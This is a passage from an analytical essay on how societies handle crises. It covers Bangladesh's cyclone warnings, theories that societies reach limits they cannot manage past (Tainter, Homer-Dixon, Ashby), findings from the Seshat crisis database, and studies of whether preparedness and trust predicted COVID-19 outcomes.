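Alam rates all three as Category 4 storms on the five-point hurricane scale, but *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* puts the first in Category 3 and the second in Category 5, so the storms are only roughly comparable. Death tolls have since fallen further, to about 20 in Cyclone Amphan in 2020, according to the World Bank's *Climate finance protects the vulnerable* (2020), and to none in Cyclone Mocha in 2023, according to Prothom Alo's *Disaster deaths decline but damage rises on hotter planet*. But Alam finds that no Category 4 storm has struck Bangladesh since Sidr, so the later tolls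 are weak evidence of how the country would cope with another.

The volunteer program was almost twenty years old when Cyclone Gorky killed 140,000 people in Bangladesh in 1991. Warnings reached the villages, but many residents did not believe them, feared thieves or had no shelter nearby. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* reports a survey covering 1,123 people. Nearly 22 percent of those who did not reach a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, but the difference is so large that warnings must have helped people much less if they had no strong building within reach.

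### Dividing the credit

More evacuation explains little of the fall in deaths between 1991 and 2007. The share of people who stayed at home fell from about 70 to 59 percent. If those who stayed had been as likely to die as in 1991, deaths would have fallen by only about a sixth, from 140,000 to some 118,000, but they fell by about 97 percent. The calculation is crude, because the surveys covered different places and could question only survivors, and the people who left in 2007 may have been the ones in most danger. Even so, other factors must have mattered a great deal.

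Cyclone Sidr's lower death toll was partly luck. *Why relatively fewer people died* (Paul, 2009) attributes it in part to how long the storm lasted and to when and where it came ashore. Coastal forest and embankments also helped. The state was responsible for the embankments, much of the replanted forest and the forecasts.

The volunteers' contribution is harder to estimate. Most coastal residents had no radio or television, so someone had to bring them the warning. But Haque, Haider and colleagues, some of whom work for or with the program, support their case with a graph in which deaths fall as the number of volunteers rises. Anything else that grew over those decades, such as schooling, would produce a similar graph. *Relationality* is more careful and credits the program "at least anecdotally".

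Foreign aid went into the same warnings and shelters, so its effect is even harder to isolate. American and Japanese satellites supplied data for the forecasts, and donors paid for many of the shelters.

Rising income also made people safer. The United Nations' *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* credits better schooling, health care and sanitation as well as less poverty. Among 362 older household heads whom Alam interviewed, the proportion living in houses at least partly of brick had risen from 3 to 17 percent. Many of their neighbors now shelter in such houses, so this protection comes from mutual aid as well as income. It matters because public shelters can hold 2.4 million people, according to ICCCAD's *50 years of cyclone preparedness success in saving lives but not livelihood*, whereas Alam puts the coastal population at 35 million.

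Disaster deaths have fallen worldwide as people have become less vulnerable, according to Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters*, so Bangladesh would probably have improved somewhat without any special program. But Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* cites an investigation that found the country had done unusually well given its risks and economy. The contrast with Myanmar supports this finding. Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 people there in 2008, six months after Sidr. Foreign forecasters had warned of the storm days earlier, but Haque, Hashizume and colleagues report that little information reached the public and that there was no published record of any cyclone shelters. Myanmar lacked both an effective official response and an organized local warning system, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

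It may not be possible to divide the benefit into exact shares. A warning may save a life only if someone forecasts the storm, someone else carries the message and a strong building stands nearby. Removing any one of these would then lose the whole benefit. Trust is also only one requirement. In Alam's interviews, 94 percent of people said they trusted the warnings, compared with 54 percent who recalled trusting them in 1991. Yet 37 percent had stayed at home in the latest severe cyclone. Their reasons included crowded shelters, animals they would not leave and the risk of theft, and some already lived in sturdy houses. Alam interviewed older people who were available, so younger residents may behave differently.

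### Scale, anonymity and high stakes

The main objection to this view is that cooperation between neighbors may not extend to millions of strangers. In a large population, people are less likely to notice who is cheating, which lowers q in the condition above. A crisis can also make cheating more tempting. If Upper Town could gain 10 instead of 4 by not paying, δ would have to be above 0.8 even if Lower Town always noticed. People who doubt that they will survive or meet again also have less reason to protect their reputations.

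Ostrom accepted much of this. In her experiments, strangers who could not talk to one another behaved roughly as selfishly as standard theory predicts. Practice also matters. The Bangladeshi volunteers faced 18 severe cyclones in their first 35 years, whereas in a town that floods once a century, nobody remembers what worked.

Ostrom replied with the last of her eight conditions, that a large group can consist of many small ones in which people still know each other, while larger bodies do what the small ones can't. When she and her colleagues studied American police forces in the 1970s, they found no large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. But they also found that metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organizations provided services such as crime laboratories and radio communication. Bangladesh divides the work similarly,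 with village teams of 20 volunteers and a national weather service that uses foreign satellites. Overlap between organizations also provides backups, so if a radio fails, a village may still hear the warning from its mosque's loudspeaker.

This view is convincing for problems that divide into local tasks, such as evacuating a coast. It is less convincing when local groups gain by passing harm on to one another, because a higher authority then has to stop them, and there is often no such authority between countries. Local organisations also depend on how governments treat them. In a district of Uganda, previously stable forests began to shrink after the government decentralised control without properly informing local officials and users. Even successful local organisations need upkeep. Haque, Haider and colleagues worry that younger Bangladeshi volunteers lack the sense of mission of those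 who joined around independence. The programme has debated paying volunteers, which might keep them from leaving but could also weaken their wish to help.

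## The view that societies reach limits they cannot manage past

The most pessimistic explanation of why societies fail in crises begins with the upkeep of their earlier solutions. Societies create tax offices, courts, dikes and volunteer networks to solve particular problems, then have to maintain them long afterward. On this view, a society with a strong state, willing rulers and trusting citizens may still fail because the next problem demands more than any of its institutions can deliver.

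### Tainter's curve

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter made the best-known case for such limits in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) summarizes his argument. Societies are organizations for solving problems, and they tend to solve them by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, specialists, rules and levels of administration. This complexity takes energy and requires more resources per person, and beyond some point each addition achieves less than the one before. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, which need not kill many people.

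On a graph with complexity along the bottom and its total benefit up the side, the curve climbs steeply at first because people start with the cheapest and most effective solutions, such as a canal to the best land. It then flattens, peaks and falls. The table uses an invented curve in which the total benefit of C units of complexity is 12C − C².

| Complexity | Total benefit | Benefit added by the latest unit |
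|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 |
| 8 | 32 | −3 |
| 10 | 20 | −7 |

A society at complexity level 10 gets no more benefit than it did at level 2 but has to support five times the complexity. Breaking up into simpler units would then relieve its people of much of that burden, so Tainter thinks collapse can be a sensible response. Trouble may begin well before the benefits peak. USV's *Joseph Tainter* (2022) describes two ways this can happen: the society has too little in reserve to survive a shock, or people who bear an unfair share of the burden begin to resist.

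Rome is one of Tainter's main examples. For a long time, conquest paid for itself. After seizing the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BCE, the Republic stopped taxing the property of its citizens in Italy. But Rome eventually ran out of rich neighbors it could easily defeat. The emperors then had to rely mostly on taxes from each year's harvest, while the army cost as much in bad years as in good ones. When they ran short, they put less silver in the coins. Nero made a large cut in 64 CE, and by about 270 the coins contained less than 5 percent silver.

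After the invasions and civil wars of the third century, the emperors Diocletian and Constantine enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. This kept the empire together, but it cost far more than earlier solutions and won no new territory. In Tainter's account, overtaxed peasants abandoned their land, revenue fell, and by the fifth century the western government could no longer pay enough soldiers.

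The eastern half of the empire had similar institutions and lasted until 1453, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. The historian Peter Heather puts more weight on Rome's enemies. When the Vandals took Carthage in 439, for example, the western government lost the revenue of its richest provinces. Tainter replies that the eastern empire survived the Arab conquests of the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration. This is plausible, but it means that a society past the peak of the curve can sometimes simplify without collapsing.

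New resources can also move the peak. Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, argues that problem-solving systems eventually either need growing supplies of energy or collapse. Coal and oil have so far supported much more complexity than Rome ever had. The curve also has no agreed units, so historians usually decide that a society had passed its peak because they know it fell, which is the same circular reasoning that makes state capacity hard to test.

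### Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon focuses more on ideas than on costs. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), he argues that the need for ingenuity, meaning practical ideas for solving technical and social problems, can grow faster than the supply. The book opens with the crew of an airliner that lost its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989. They had minutes to work out how to steer with the engines alone, and Homer-Dixon thinks whole societies increasingly face something similar.

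The need for new ideas grows because populations are larger, economies are more tightly connected and events move faster. The supply of ideas can lag because research takes time, and because a technical idea is often useless without a social one, such as a way to share the cost of a new irrigation system. Scarcity can make matters worse if it leads groups to fight over what is left and block reforms that would hurt them.

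Suppose a society starts with 20 percent more ingenuity than it needs, but the need grows by 3 percent a year and the supply by only 2 percent. The surplus disappears after about 19 years. Nothing looks wrong until then, so a long record of success would be poor evidence that the society can cope with what comes next.

Economists reasonably reply that scarcity raises prices, which rewards people who find substitutes. Ideas can also spread, so a village can use a better seed that was bred elsewhere. Homer-Dixon answers that this requires working markets, schools and research institutes, which are themselves products of social ingenuity and which many poor countries lack. His argument is therefore more convincing for particular countries than for the world. But nobody has found a way to measure ingenuity in advance, so the growth rates in the example are invented, and a real gap becomes visible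 only when a society fails.

### Ashby's law and the speed of decisions

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a more precise limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter.

Suppose a keeper uses a gate to hold a lake at its normal level. The river pushes the lake up by one step, down by one step or not at all, and the gate has three settings that do the same. The keeper can cancel whatever the river does. If the gate sticks and can no longer raise the lake, he has no answer when the river is low. Now suppose the river can push the lake anywhere from four steps down to four steps up, which makes nine possibilities, and the gate can move it only by −3, 0 or +3. He can keep the lake within one step of normal, but he can't do better, because each setting exactly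 cancels only one state of the river. In general,

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

which here is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Skill and effort make no difference to this minimum.

Ashby's law assumes that any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance, which is often false. A high embankment keeps out every flood lower than its top, and a full granary helps after drought, flood or locusts, as it did in Qing China. A government therefore needs separate responses only for disturbances that require different treatment. It can also let each village choose its own response, which gives the country as a whole a far greater variety of responses than any ministry has. The law is therefore a better argument against managing everything from the capital with one set of rules than for the claim that modern problems are unmanageable.

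A response also has to be quick compared with how fast the problem changes. Suppose the river moves at random each day among the original three states, and the keeper has all three settings but acts on yesterday's reading. The lake will be normal only one day in three, as often as if he had never touched the gate. On two days in nine it will be two steps off, which would never happen if he left the gate alone. If the river instead stayed in each state for ten days, he would be wrong on at most one day in ten.

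For a problem that grows, delay also makes the eventual task larger. If a problem doubles every T days and a government takes D days to notice it, decide what to do and carry out the decision, the problem will have grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

With a doubling time of five days and a delay of 30, the government faces a problem 64 times as large as the one it should have noticed. A parliament that takes a year to pass a law may therefore be quick enough for an aging population and hopeless for an epidemic. (People who doubt that legislation can keep up with AI make the same comparison.)

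Governments can partly overcome the limit on decision speed by deciding in advance. For example, a harbor doctor with standing authority to quarantine ships does not have to wait for parliament. However, standing rules cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and an official with enough discretion to handle other dangers may abuse it. Particular procedures can be too slow, but this limits a whole society only if no procedure could be both fast and acceptable.

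### What 168 past crises show

Measuring how often societies reach limits requires cases that were not chosen for their endings, as stories about Rome are. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), who work with the Seshat databank, therefore assembled 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*. FJehn (2024), in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, explains that these researchers define a crisis as a period in which unrest or institutional failure appears to be rising compared with the previous 50 years or so. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but durations ranged from less than one year to more than 200.

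The researchers score a crisis's severity by counting how many of the 15 bad outcomes listed in Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* occurred. These include population loss, epidemics, elites losing their status or their lives, uprisings, revolutions, civil wars, conquest, the breakup of the state, and the assassination or removal of a ruler. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the crises ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or collapse.

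That description covers crises with very different outcomes. According to FJehn's summary, about half involved a civil war, but only about 5 percent ended in some kind of collapse. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) gives much grimmer figures, with 75 percent ending in revolution or civil war and 60 percent in the end of the state. It counts conquest and fragmentation as the end of a state, which may explain much of the difference. It also reports the numbers second-hand, and they may come from an earlier set of cases. Crises were clearly often violent, but the data do not show that most of them destroyed the society.

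They do not give the limits view much support either. Hoyer and colleagues found that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. In a 2024 preprint, they also reported that a state's territory, religion, administrative size and place in history did little to predict the outcomes. If complexity made societies fragile, states with large administrations should have done noticeably worse. The best evidence for Tainter is that crises were slightly more severe in the second half of a state's life, and that states with more elaborate administrations reformed less often. FJehn thinks this is consistent with diminishing returns, but the trend in severity is weak.

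More severe crises also did not lead to more reform, which counts against the expectation that a large enough disaster will force a society to fix its institutions. Reforms followed in 65 percent of cases with a revolution and 23 percent of those without one, but severity made no difference within either group.

### How far to trust the scores

The severity score, out of 15, is cruder than it looks. Around 1000–1150, the Tiwanaku Empire in the Andes fell and people abandoned its capital. Seshat codes three of the 15 outcomes as present or probably present, three as absent, and nine as unknown. In China, during the crisis of 11 BCE to 9 CE, the regent Wang Mang poisoned an emperor, faced several uprisings and took the throne. Seshat codes three outcomes as present there and the other 12 as absent. If a researcher treats unknown outcomes as absent, the fall of the Tiwanaku Empire and Wang Mang's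 seizure of power both score 3. The score also gives an epidemic the same weight as a deposed king, and counts a successful revolution twice, as a revolution and as a success. *Navigating Polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) used 13 outcomes and left out revolutions.

Selection bias may matter even more. The researchers asked historians and searched the literature for crises, including ones that never fully developed, and found about 250. They dropped 82 because too little information survived. People write less about mild crises. Suppose half of all crises ended mildly, and historians noticed 80 percent of the severe ones but only 20 percent of the mild ones. Then 80 percent of the crises in the database would be severe. The finding that most crises ended badly could therefore largely reflect which crises people remember.

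### Four crises that societies averted

In *Crises Averted* (2025), Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues examine four cases from the mild end of the scale. They use a theory, developed by the sociologist Jack Goldstone and later by their colleague Peter Turchin, in which three pressures build up before a crisis. Ordinary people become poorer, more people compete for a fixed number of elite positions, and the state runs short of money. All four societies had violent unrest but avoided the civil war or revolution that often follows.

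| Case | Main reforms | Outside help | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Republican Rome, 494–287 BCE | Debt relief, land for farmers, political rights for commoners | Land from conquest, and wars that made elites need willing soldiers | Political violence returned in 133 BCE and led to a century of civil wars |
| Chartist-era England, 1819–1838 | Wider right to vote, labor laws | Emigration and colonial wealth | No revolution |
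| Reform-era Russia, 1855–1881 | End of serfdom, new courts, more schooling | Territory from earlier conquests | Assassination of the tsar in 1881, revolution in 1917 |
| Progressive-era United States, 1914–1939 | Labor rights, income tax, pensions | Earlier expansion, and a world war that diverted attention from conflict at home | Lower unrest and inequality until the 1970s |

In their policy brief, Hoyer and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should reduce inequality, expand the state's ability to tax and administer, and persuade elites to give up some short-term advantages for the sake of stability. The American case illustrates all three. J. P. Morgan encouraged President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate a coal strike in 1902. John D. Rockefeller Jr. began to promote elected worker representatives after a bloody conflict at Colorado coal mines that he partly owned. The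 new income tax then gave the federal government money for larger programs.

These factors are plausible, but four successes cannot establish them. Suppose there are 20 possible factors, each of which is present in half of all crises and has no effect. Each factor has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in all four cases, so on average more than one of the 20 will do so by chance. To learn which factors matter, the researchers would need to compare each success with a failure that started under similar pressure. They acknowledge that the four societies may have faced less pressure than others. The Roman state was not short of money, as far as anyone can tell, and in England a shortage was only a minor problem.

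The paper makes some useful comparisons. France and Spain also had colonies, yet both had revolutions in the period when England avoided one. Ireland had more emigration than England in proportion to its population, and more unrest. Colonies and emigration were therefore not enough to keep the peace. The policy brief's contrasting example of failure is fourteenth-century Egypt, whose Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments during floods and plague. The brief says that their empire collapsed "not long after" the civil war that followed, but the Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

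The English case has problems too. Hoyer and colleagues end the crisis in 1838, before the general strikes of 1842 and the riots of 1848. They also describe the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to give the poor more support, whereas most historians see it as an attempt to spend less on them. Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. It conceded most of their demands only over several decades, so repression and rising wages may explain the calm just as well as reform does.

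Russia was not a lasting success. Alexander II freed the serfs over the objections of much of the nobility, but to win enough support he made the serfs pay for the land they received. Many ended up with less or worse land, and their total obligations barely changed. Hoyer and colleagues concede that the reforms may only have delayed the crisis. The delay had some value, since a generation of Russians avoided a civil war, but the causes of the unrest remained. If Russia does not count, and Rome counts only for its first century and a half of calm, the lasting successes are England and the United States, which were among the richest and fastest-growing economies of their time. Rising incomes made it easier for their elites to share, and might have eased the crises even if the elites had not shared.

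### Historians' objections to collapse

Many historians think writers on collapse exaggerate how often it happens. John Haldon and his colleagues object in *Demystifying Collapse* (2020) that the word dramatizes the past and draws attention away from people's own decisions. The same change may also look like collapse to a king who loses his palace but not to a farmer who no longer pays him tribute.

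Residents of Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, left after severe drought in the ninth century. But Complexity Science Hub's *Why do some environmental shocks lead to disaster while others don’t?* reports that many of them resettled in smaller communities nearby, probably without mass deaths, and kept much of their way of life. Seshat's entry for the years 900 to 1000 records that the state broke up into 15 to 20 smaller ones, which often fought each other, while the valley's population rose to its highest level yet. Tainter could accept this example, because he defines collapse as lost complexity and thinks it can leave people better off, but it is harder to reconcile with the popular idea that collapse means disaster for everyone.

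In a related criticism, published in *Nature* in 2021, Dagomar Degroot and his colleagues argued that research on past climate changes pays too much attention to disasters and often ignores how much the weather varied from place to place. They found five ways in which societies survived or even did well: taking new opportunities, relying on resilient sources of energy, drawing on trade or an empire's resources, reforming their institutions, and migrating or changing their way of life. In the cold seventeenth century, for instance, Dutch merchants profited from selling grain where harvests had failed. Such trade helps a society only if its neighbors' harvests do not all fail at once.

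Adaptation can also involve severe hardship. In the late sixteenth century, the Ottoman Empire faced repeated drought, unusual cold and many rebellions. It kept its main institutions and lasted several hundred more years, but many of its subjects suffered badly. These cases show that societies often have more options than a theory of limits implies. They do not show that every society has such options, because researchers looking for adaptation can be as selective in their cases as those looking for collapse.

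### Telling a limit from a failure of will

A 2010 Econlib post quotes a summary of Tainter in which societies fail to simplify because they can't, not because they don't want to. But according to the same passage, elites resist even moderate simplification because it makes them uncomfortable, which sounds like a failure of will. The western Roman Empire had both problems. Its emperors wanted to raise the money and recruits their army needed, but they could not stop some of the richest landowners from avoiding taxes and keeping their laborers out of the draft. Those landowners could have paid, but each preferred that others do so. Whether this was a limit depends on whether one means a limit on the government or on the society as a whole.

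Some evidence can help separate the two. If a similar society succeeded at the same task, as in the example of the flooded town, a true limit is unlikely. A limit is more likely if spending on a problem rose for decades while results got worse, and reforms aimed at waste and corruption made no difference. It is also more likely if the rulers failed despite having everything to lose, because a government that loses its own capital probably did what it could.

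Even when a society makes an all-out effort and fails, the failure may not show that it had reached a limit. In 468, the eastern emperor Leo sent an enormous fleet to take North Africa back from the Vandals, which probably cost more than a year's revenue. The commander agreed to a truce of several days. The Vandals waited for a favorable wind, then sent burning ships into his anchored fleet. The expedition failed completely, and the western empire ended within a decade. Historians can't rerun the battle to find out whether the Romans had reached a limit or had an incompetent admiral and bad luck. A better commander might have recovered the provinces that had paid for much of the western army, without the empire becoming any less complex.

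## Did capable and prepared states do better against COVID-19?

The COVID-19 pandemic is better evidence than a single lost battle, because almost every government faced the same virus within a few months. Their results varied widely, and the American death rate was more than 80 times Taiwan's (Goldschmidt 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*). Experts had also rated most countries' readiness just before the pandemic began, so researchers could compare those ratings with the results.

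### What the experts scored in 2019

A preparedness index scores how ready a country is for a crisis before it happens. The best known is the Global Health Security Index, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners published in October 2019. They used public documents to rate 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, complying with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers general conditions such as government effectiveness and public trust in medical advice. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2.

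The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar system, the Joint External Evaluation, which assesses countries that volunteer. The two sets of scores are closely correlated (0.82), according to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020). But neither predicted early death tolls. By July 2020, countries with higher scores had, if anything, reported more deaths per head.

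### Preparedness and trust in 177 countries

The largest of these comparisons, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covers 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It uses estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which tries to correct official figures for missed infections and deaths. It analyzes infections per head separately from the share of infected people who died, because preventing infection and treating the sick are different tasks.

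They first adjusted each country's results for conditions that its government could not quickly change. These included season, altitude, population density and national income for infections, and age, income, obesity and smoking for deaths among the infected. They then compared the adjusted results with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. With 28 tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so they required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 28, or about 0.0018. Finally, they examined whether trust and corruption were related to vaccination and to how much people reduced their movements.

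Neither preparedness index had a meaningful association with infections or with deaths among the infected. Nor did hospital beds, health spending, government effectiveness or state fragility. However, trust in government and trust between people were both associated with fewer infections. If these associations were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9 percent, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by 40.3 percent. Denmark usually ranks near the top in surveys of trust between people, so matching it would be a huge change for most countries.

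There are several reasons not to take the 40 percent figure literally. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government and neighbors behaved in the pandemic. Distrust between people was also closely related to inequality and corruption, either of which might be the real cause. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

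It is also unclear how trust prevented infections before there were vaccines. The association already existed in the first ten months, but Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relationship between trust and the largest fall in people's movements. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* suggests that people who trust their government may even take fewer precautions because they rely on it too much. The evidence is better for vaccination, which was more common in high-trust countries that could get enough doses. The United States had plenty early on, partly thanks to the government program Operation Warp Speed, but ranked only 66th in the share of residents who completed their first course.

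The order of the calculations also puts measures of state capacity at a disadvantage. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted infections for income, but then compared them with scores that they had not adjusted for income. Suppose that capacity has a true effect of β on infections, and that its correlation with income is r. Ignoring the other adjustments, this method will on average find an effect of only

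β(1 − r²)

Hanson and Sigman's index correlates with income at r = 0.79, so the method would find 38 percent of the index's true effect. It would find a larger share of trust's effect if trust is less closely tied to income. Finding no effect of government effectiveness is therefore weaker evidence against the capacity view than it seems.

Countries with less corrupt governments had fewer infections and larger falls in people's movement. This is further evidence for the capacity view, but only under definitions of state capacity that include clean government, and Lindvall and Teorell's does not.

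### Uncounted deaths and older populations

A more basic problem with early comparisons of preparedness and deaths is that better-prepared countries count a larger share of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) divided reported COVID-19 deaths by IHME's estimates of the true number. High-income countries had reported about 75 percent of their deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. If two countries at these averages each lost 100 people per 100,000, one would report 75 deaths and the other 9, and the better-prepared country would appear to have done worse.

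Prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus was more likely to kill older people. Ledesma and colleagues corrected for each problem in turn. The table shows the difference in death rates, 300 days into each country's epidemic, associated with a 10 percent higher Global Health Security score, holding income constant.

| Deaths compared | Difference in death rate | 95 percent range |
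|---|---|---|
| As reported | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated true number | −1% | −11% to +10% |
| Estimated true number, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

The corrections make preparedness appear helpful rather than harmful. They explain why the index looked so bad in the first studies, but not the result for 177 countries, because Bollyky and colleagues had already used IHME's corrected figures and adjusted for age. The studies disagree partly because they used different standards of proof. The 10 percent reduction is only just statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so it would have failed the stricter test used for 28 measures. Ledesma and colleagues also included income and preparedness in the same calculation, which avoids the bias against capacity.

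Their result depends heavily on IHME's model, however. In many poor countries nobody recorded most deaths, so the model estimates them from other information about the country. Ledesma and colleagues compared total excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) with reported COVID-19 deaths. Better-prepared countries had missed fewer deaths according to IHME's estimates, but estimates by the WHO and *The Economist* showed no clear relationship between preparedness and missed deaths. One coauthor works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. The result may still be right, but a replication by outsiders with directly counted deaths would be more convincing.

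### When the virus arrived

The date of a comparison also matters. Goldschmidt looked at 20 European countries, where deaths are easier to compare than they are worldwide. The table shows the correlation between these countries' 2019 preparedness scores and their reported COVID-19 deaths per head.

| Deaths up to | Correlation with preparedness |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
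| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Preparedness appeared useless or even harmful during the first wave, but eighteen months later it appeared to have saved lives. The virus had spread widely in western Europe first. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look well defended until they are seriously attacked.

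A small difference in timing can outweigh a large difference in competence. Suppose infections double every three and a half days, and two countries close their schools and businesses on the same date. If the virus began spreading two weeks earlier in one of them, that country will have had four more doublings, and so 16 times as many infections, when it closes. The other country will look much more capable even if both governments did the same thing.

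The later correlations do not prove that preparedness worked. National income predicted excess mortality in July 2021 about as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69), and the difference is not meaningful with only 20 countries. Vaccines were available by then, and many people in eastern Europe refused them, so the reversal could also be evidence that trust mattered.

### Preparedness or wealth?

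Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate preparedness from wealth in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using directly counted monthly deaths in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When Jang and colleagues analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened and was no longer significant in most years.

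Higher preparedness scores can go with fewer deaths even if preparedness has no effect. If rich countries scored 60 or 70 and all had 5 percent excess mortality, while poorer countries scored 40 or 50 and all had 15 percent, higher scores would go with fewer deaths overall but make no difference within either group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index mostly reflects broader differences between richer and poorer countries.

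They may be right, but dividing a small sample makes a real effect harder to find. With half as many countries in each group and a narrower range of scores, the margins of error would be roughly 60 percent wider even if nothing else changed. A capable state also helps make a country rich, so comparing only countries at the same stage of development may remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for. The sample has few poor countries, because most of them do not publish complete monthly deaths. The scores come from the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared after the pandemic had begun.

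When Jang and colleagues considered all six categories together, two of them, early detection and risk environment, predicted lower excess mortality in 2021. In an earlier study by Ledesma and others, risk environment had the strongest relationship with deaths. This is a problem for the index as a measure of pandemic preparedness, because risk environment is the category that has least to do with pandemics. A score for effective and trusted government might have predicted deaths nearly as well without any questions about laboratories or vaccines.

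Defenders reply that critics are judging the scores by the wrong standard. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that the indices are meant to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory, that a country can then fill. They say the capacities in the indices are necessary but not sufficient, since a country also needs leaders who use them and people who trust the advice. A single death toll also leaves out a lot, including when a government acted, whom it protected and what harm its measures caused.

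This defense of the checklist is reasonable, but it is hard to disprove if any failure by a well-prepared country can be blamed on its leaders. The claim that the capacities are necessary is easier to test, because it implies that countries without them will do badly. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low-scoring countries that had low adjusted infection and fatality rates. Burundi is a weak counterexample because its figures rest largely on modeling. The checklist can still be useful even if not every item on it is necessary.

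### Differences between American states

American states share a currency, a national government and a vaccine supply, so comparing them avoids some of the differences between countries. In *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses* (2024), Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge rated the capacity of all 50 states from 14 indicators, including literacy, infant mortality, poverty, murder and corruption convictions. States with more capacity had lower excess mortality from April to December 2020 and vaccinated people faster in early 2021. The governor's party made no significant difference.

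They also tested whether capacity helps a state enforce its rules. Among states that adopted all five of the restrictions studied, such as closing schools and telling people to stay at home, those with high capacity had predicted excess mortality about 8 percentage points lower. This fits the view that capacity amplifies the effects of government decisions, but the evidence is thin. The probability of seeing such a pattern by chance was about 7 percent, and 48 of the 50 states had adopted at least three of the restrictions, which left little variation to study.

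The leading example compares New York with Massachusetts. Both are wealthy, vote Democratic and adopted all five restrictions. But New York ranked 26th in capacity and had 13.1 percent excess mortality, while Massachusetts ranked 5th and had 2.5 percent.

The Massachusetts figure is hard to believe. Around 59,000 people die there in a normal year, or some 44,000 in nine months, so 2.5 percent would be about 1,100 extra deaths. The state officially recorded more than 12,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, or roughly 180 per 100,000 residents. New York's rate was just under 200, so the two states did about equally badly on this measure. An error of this size would also cast doubt on the other results for deaths, though not on those for vaccination.

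Mississippi and West Virginia make a better comparison. Mississippi ranked last in capacity and had 13.8 percent excess mortality in 2020, compared with 4.6 percent in West Virginia, which ranked 24th. By July 2022, West Virginia had the highest unadjusted COVID-19 death rate of any state, at 575 per 100,000 (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*). But many West Virginians had illnesses that made the virus more dangerous. After adjustment for age and illness, the state's rate was 322, well below Mississippi's 488.

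A larger problem is that the capacity score consists mostly of social outcomes. The murder rate and adult numeracy influence it more than any measure of how a state government works. Auerbach and colleagues chose outcomes that every government wants, so that the score would not reflect political priorities. But poverty and poor schooling can make people vulnerable to a virus whatever their officials do. In the later study by Bollyky and colleagues, a poverty rate one standard deviation above average was associated with 23 percent more deaths, and more schooling with fewer. The capacity score that predicted survival may therefore largely measure prosperity and education.

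That study also tested more direct measures of public health capacity, and found no detectable relationship between deaths and either public health spending or the number of public health workers. It did find a relationship with access to good medical care and with trust between people. One standard deviation more trust was associated with 12.9 percent fewer deaths. (The figure for trust in government across countries is the same by coincidence.) Since trust predicts better results both between countries and within one, a peculiarity of national statistics is less likely to explain the pattern. But the researchers tested each factor separately, and states with more trust also tend to be richer and better educated, so wealth or education may explain some of the relationship.

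### South Korea after MERS

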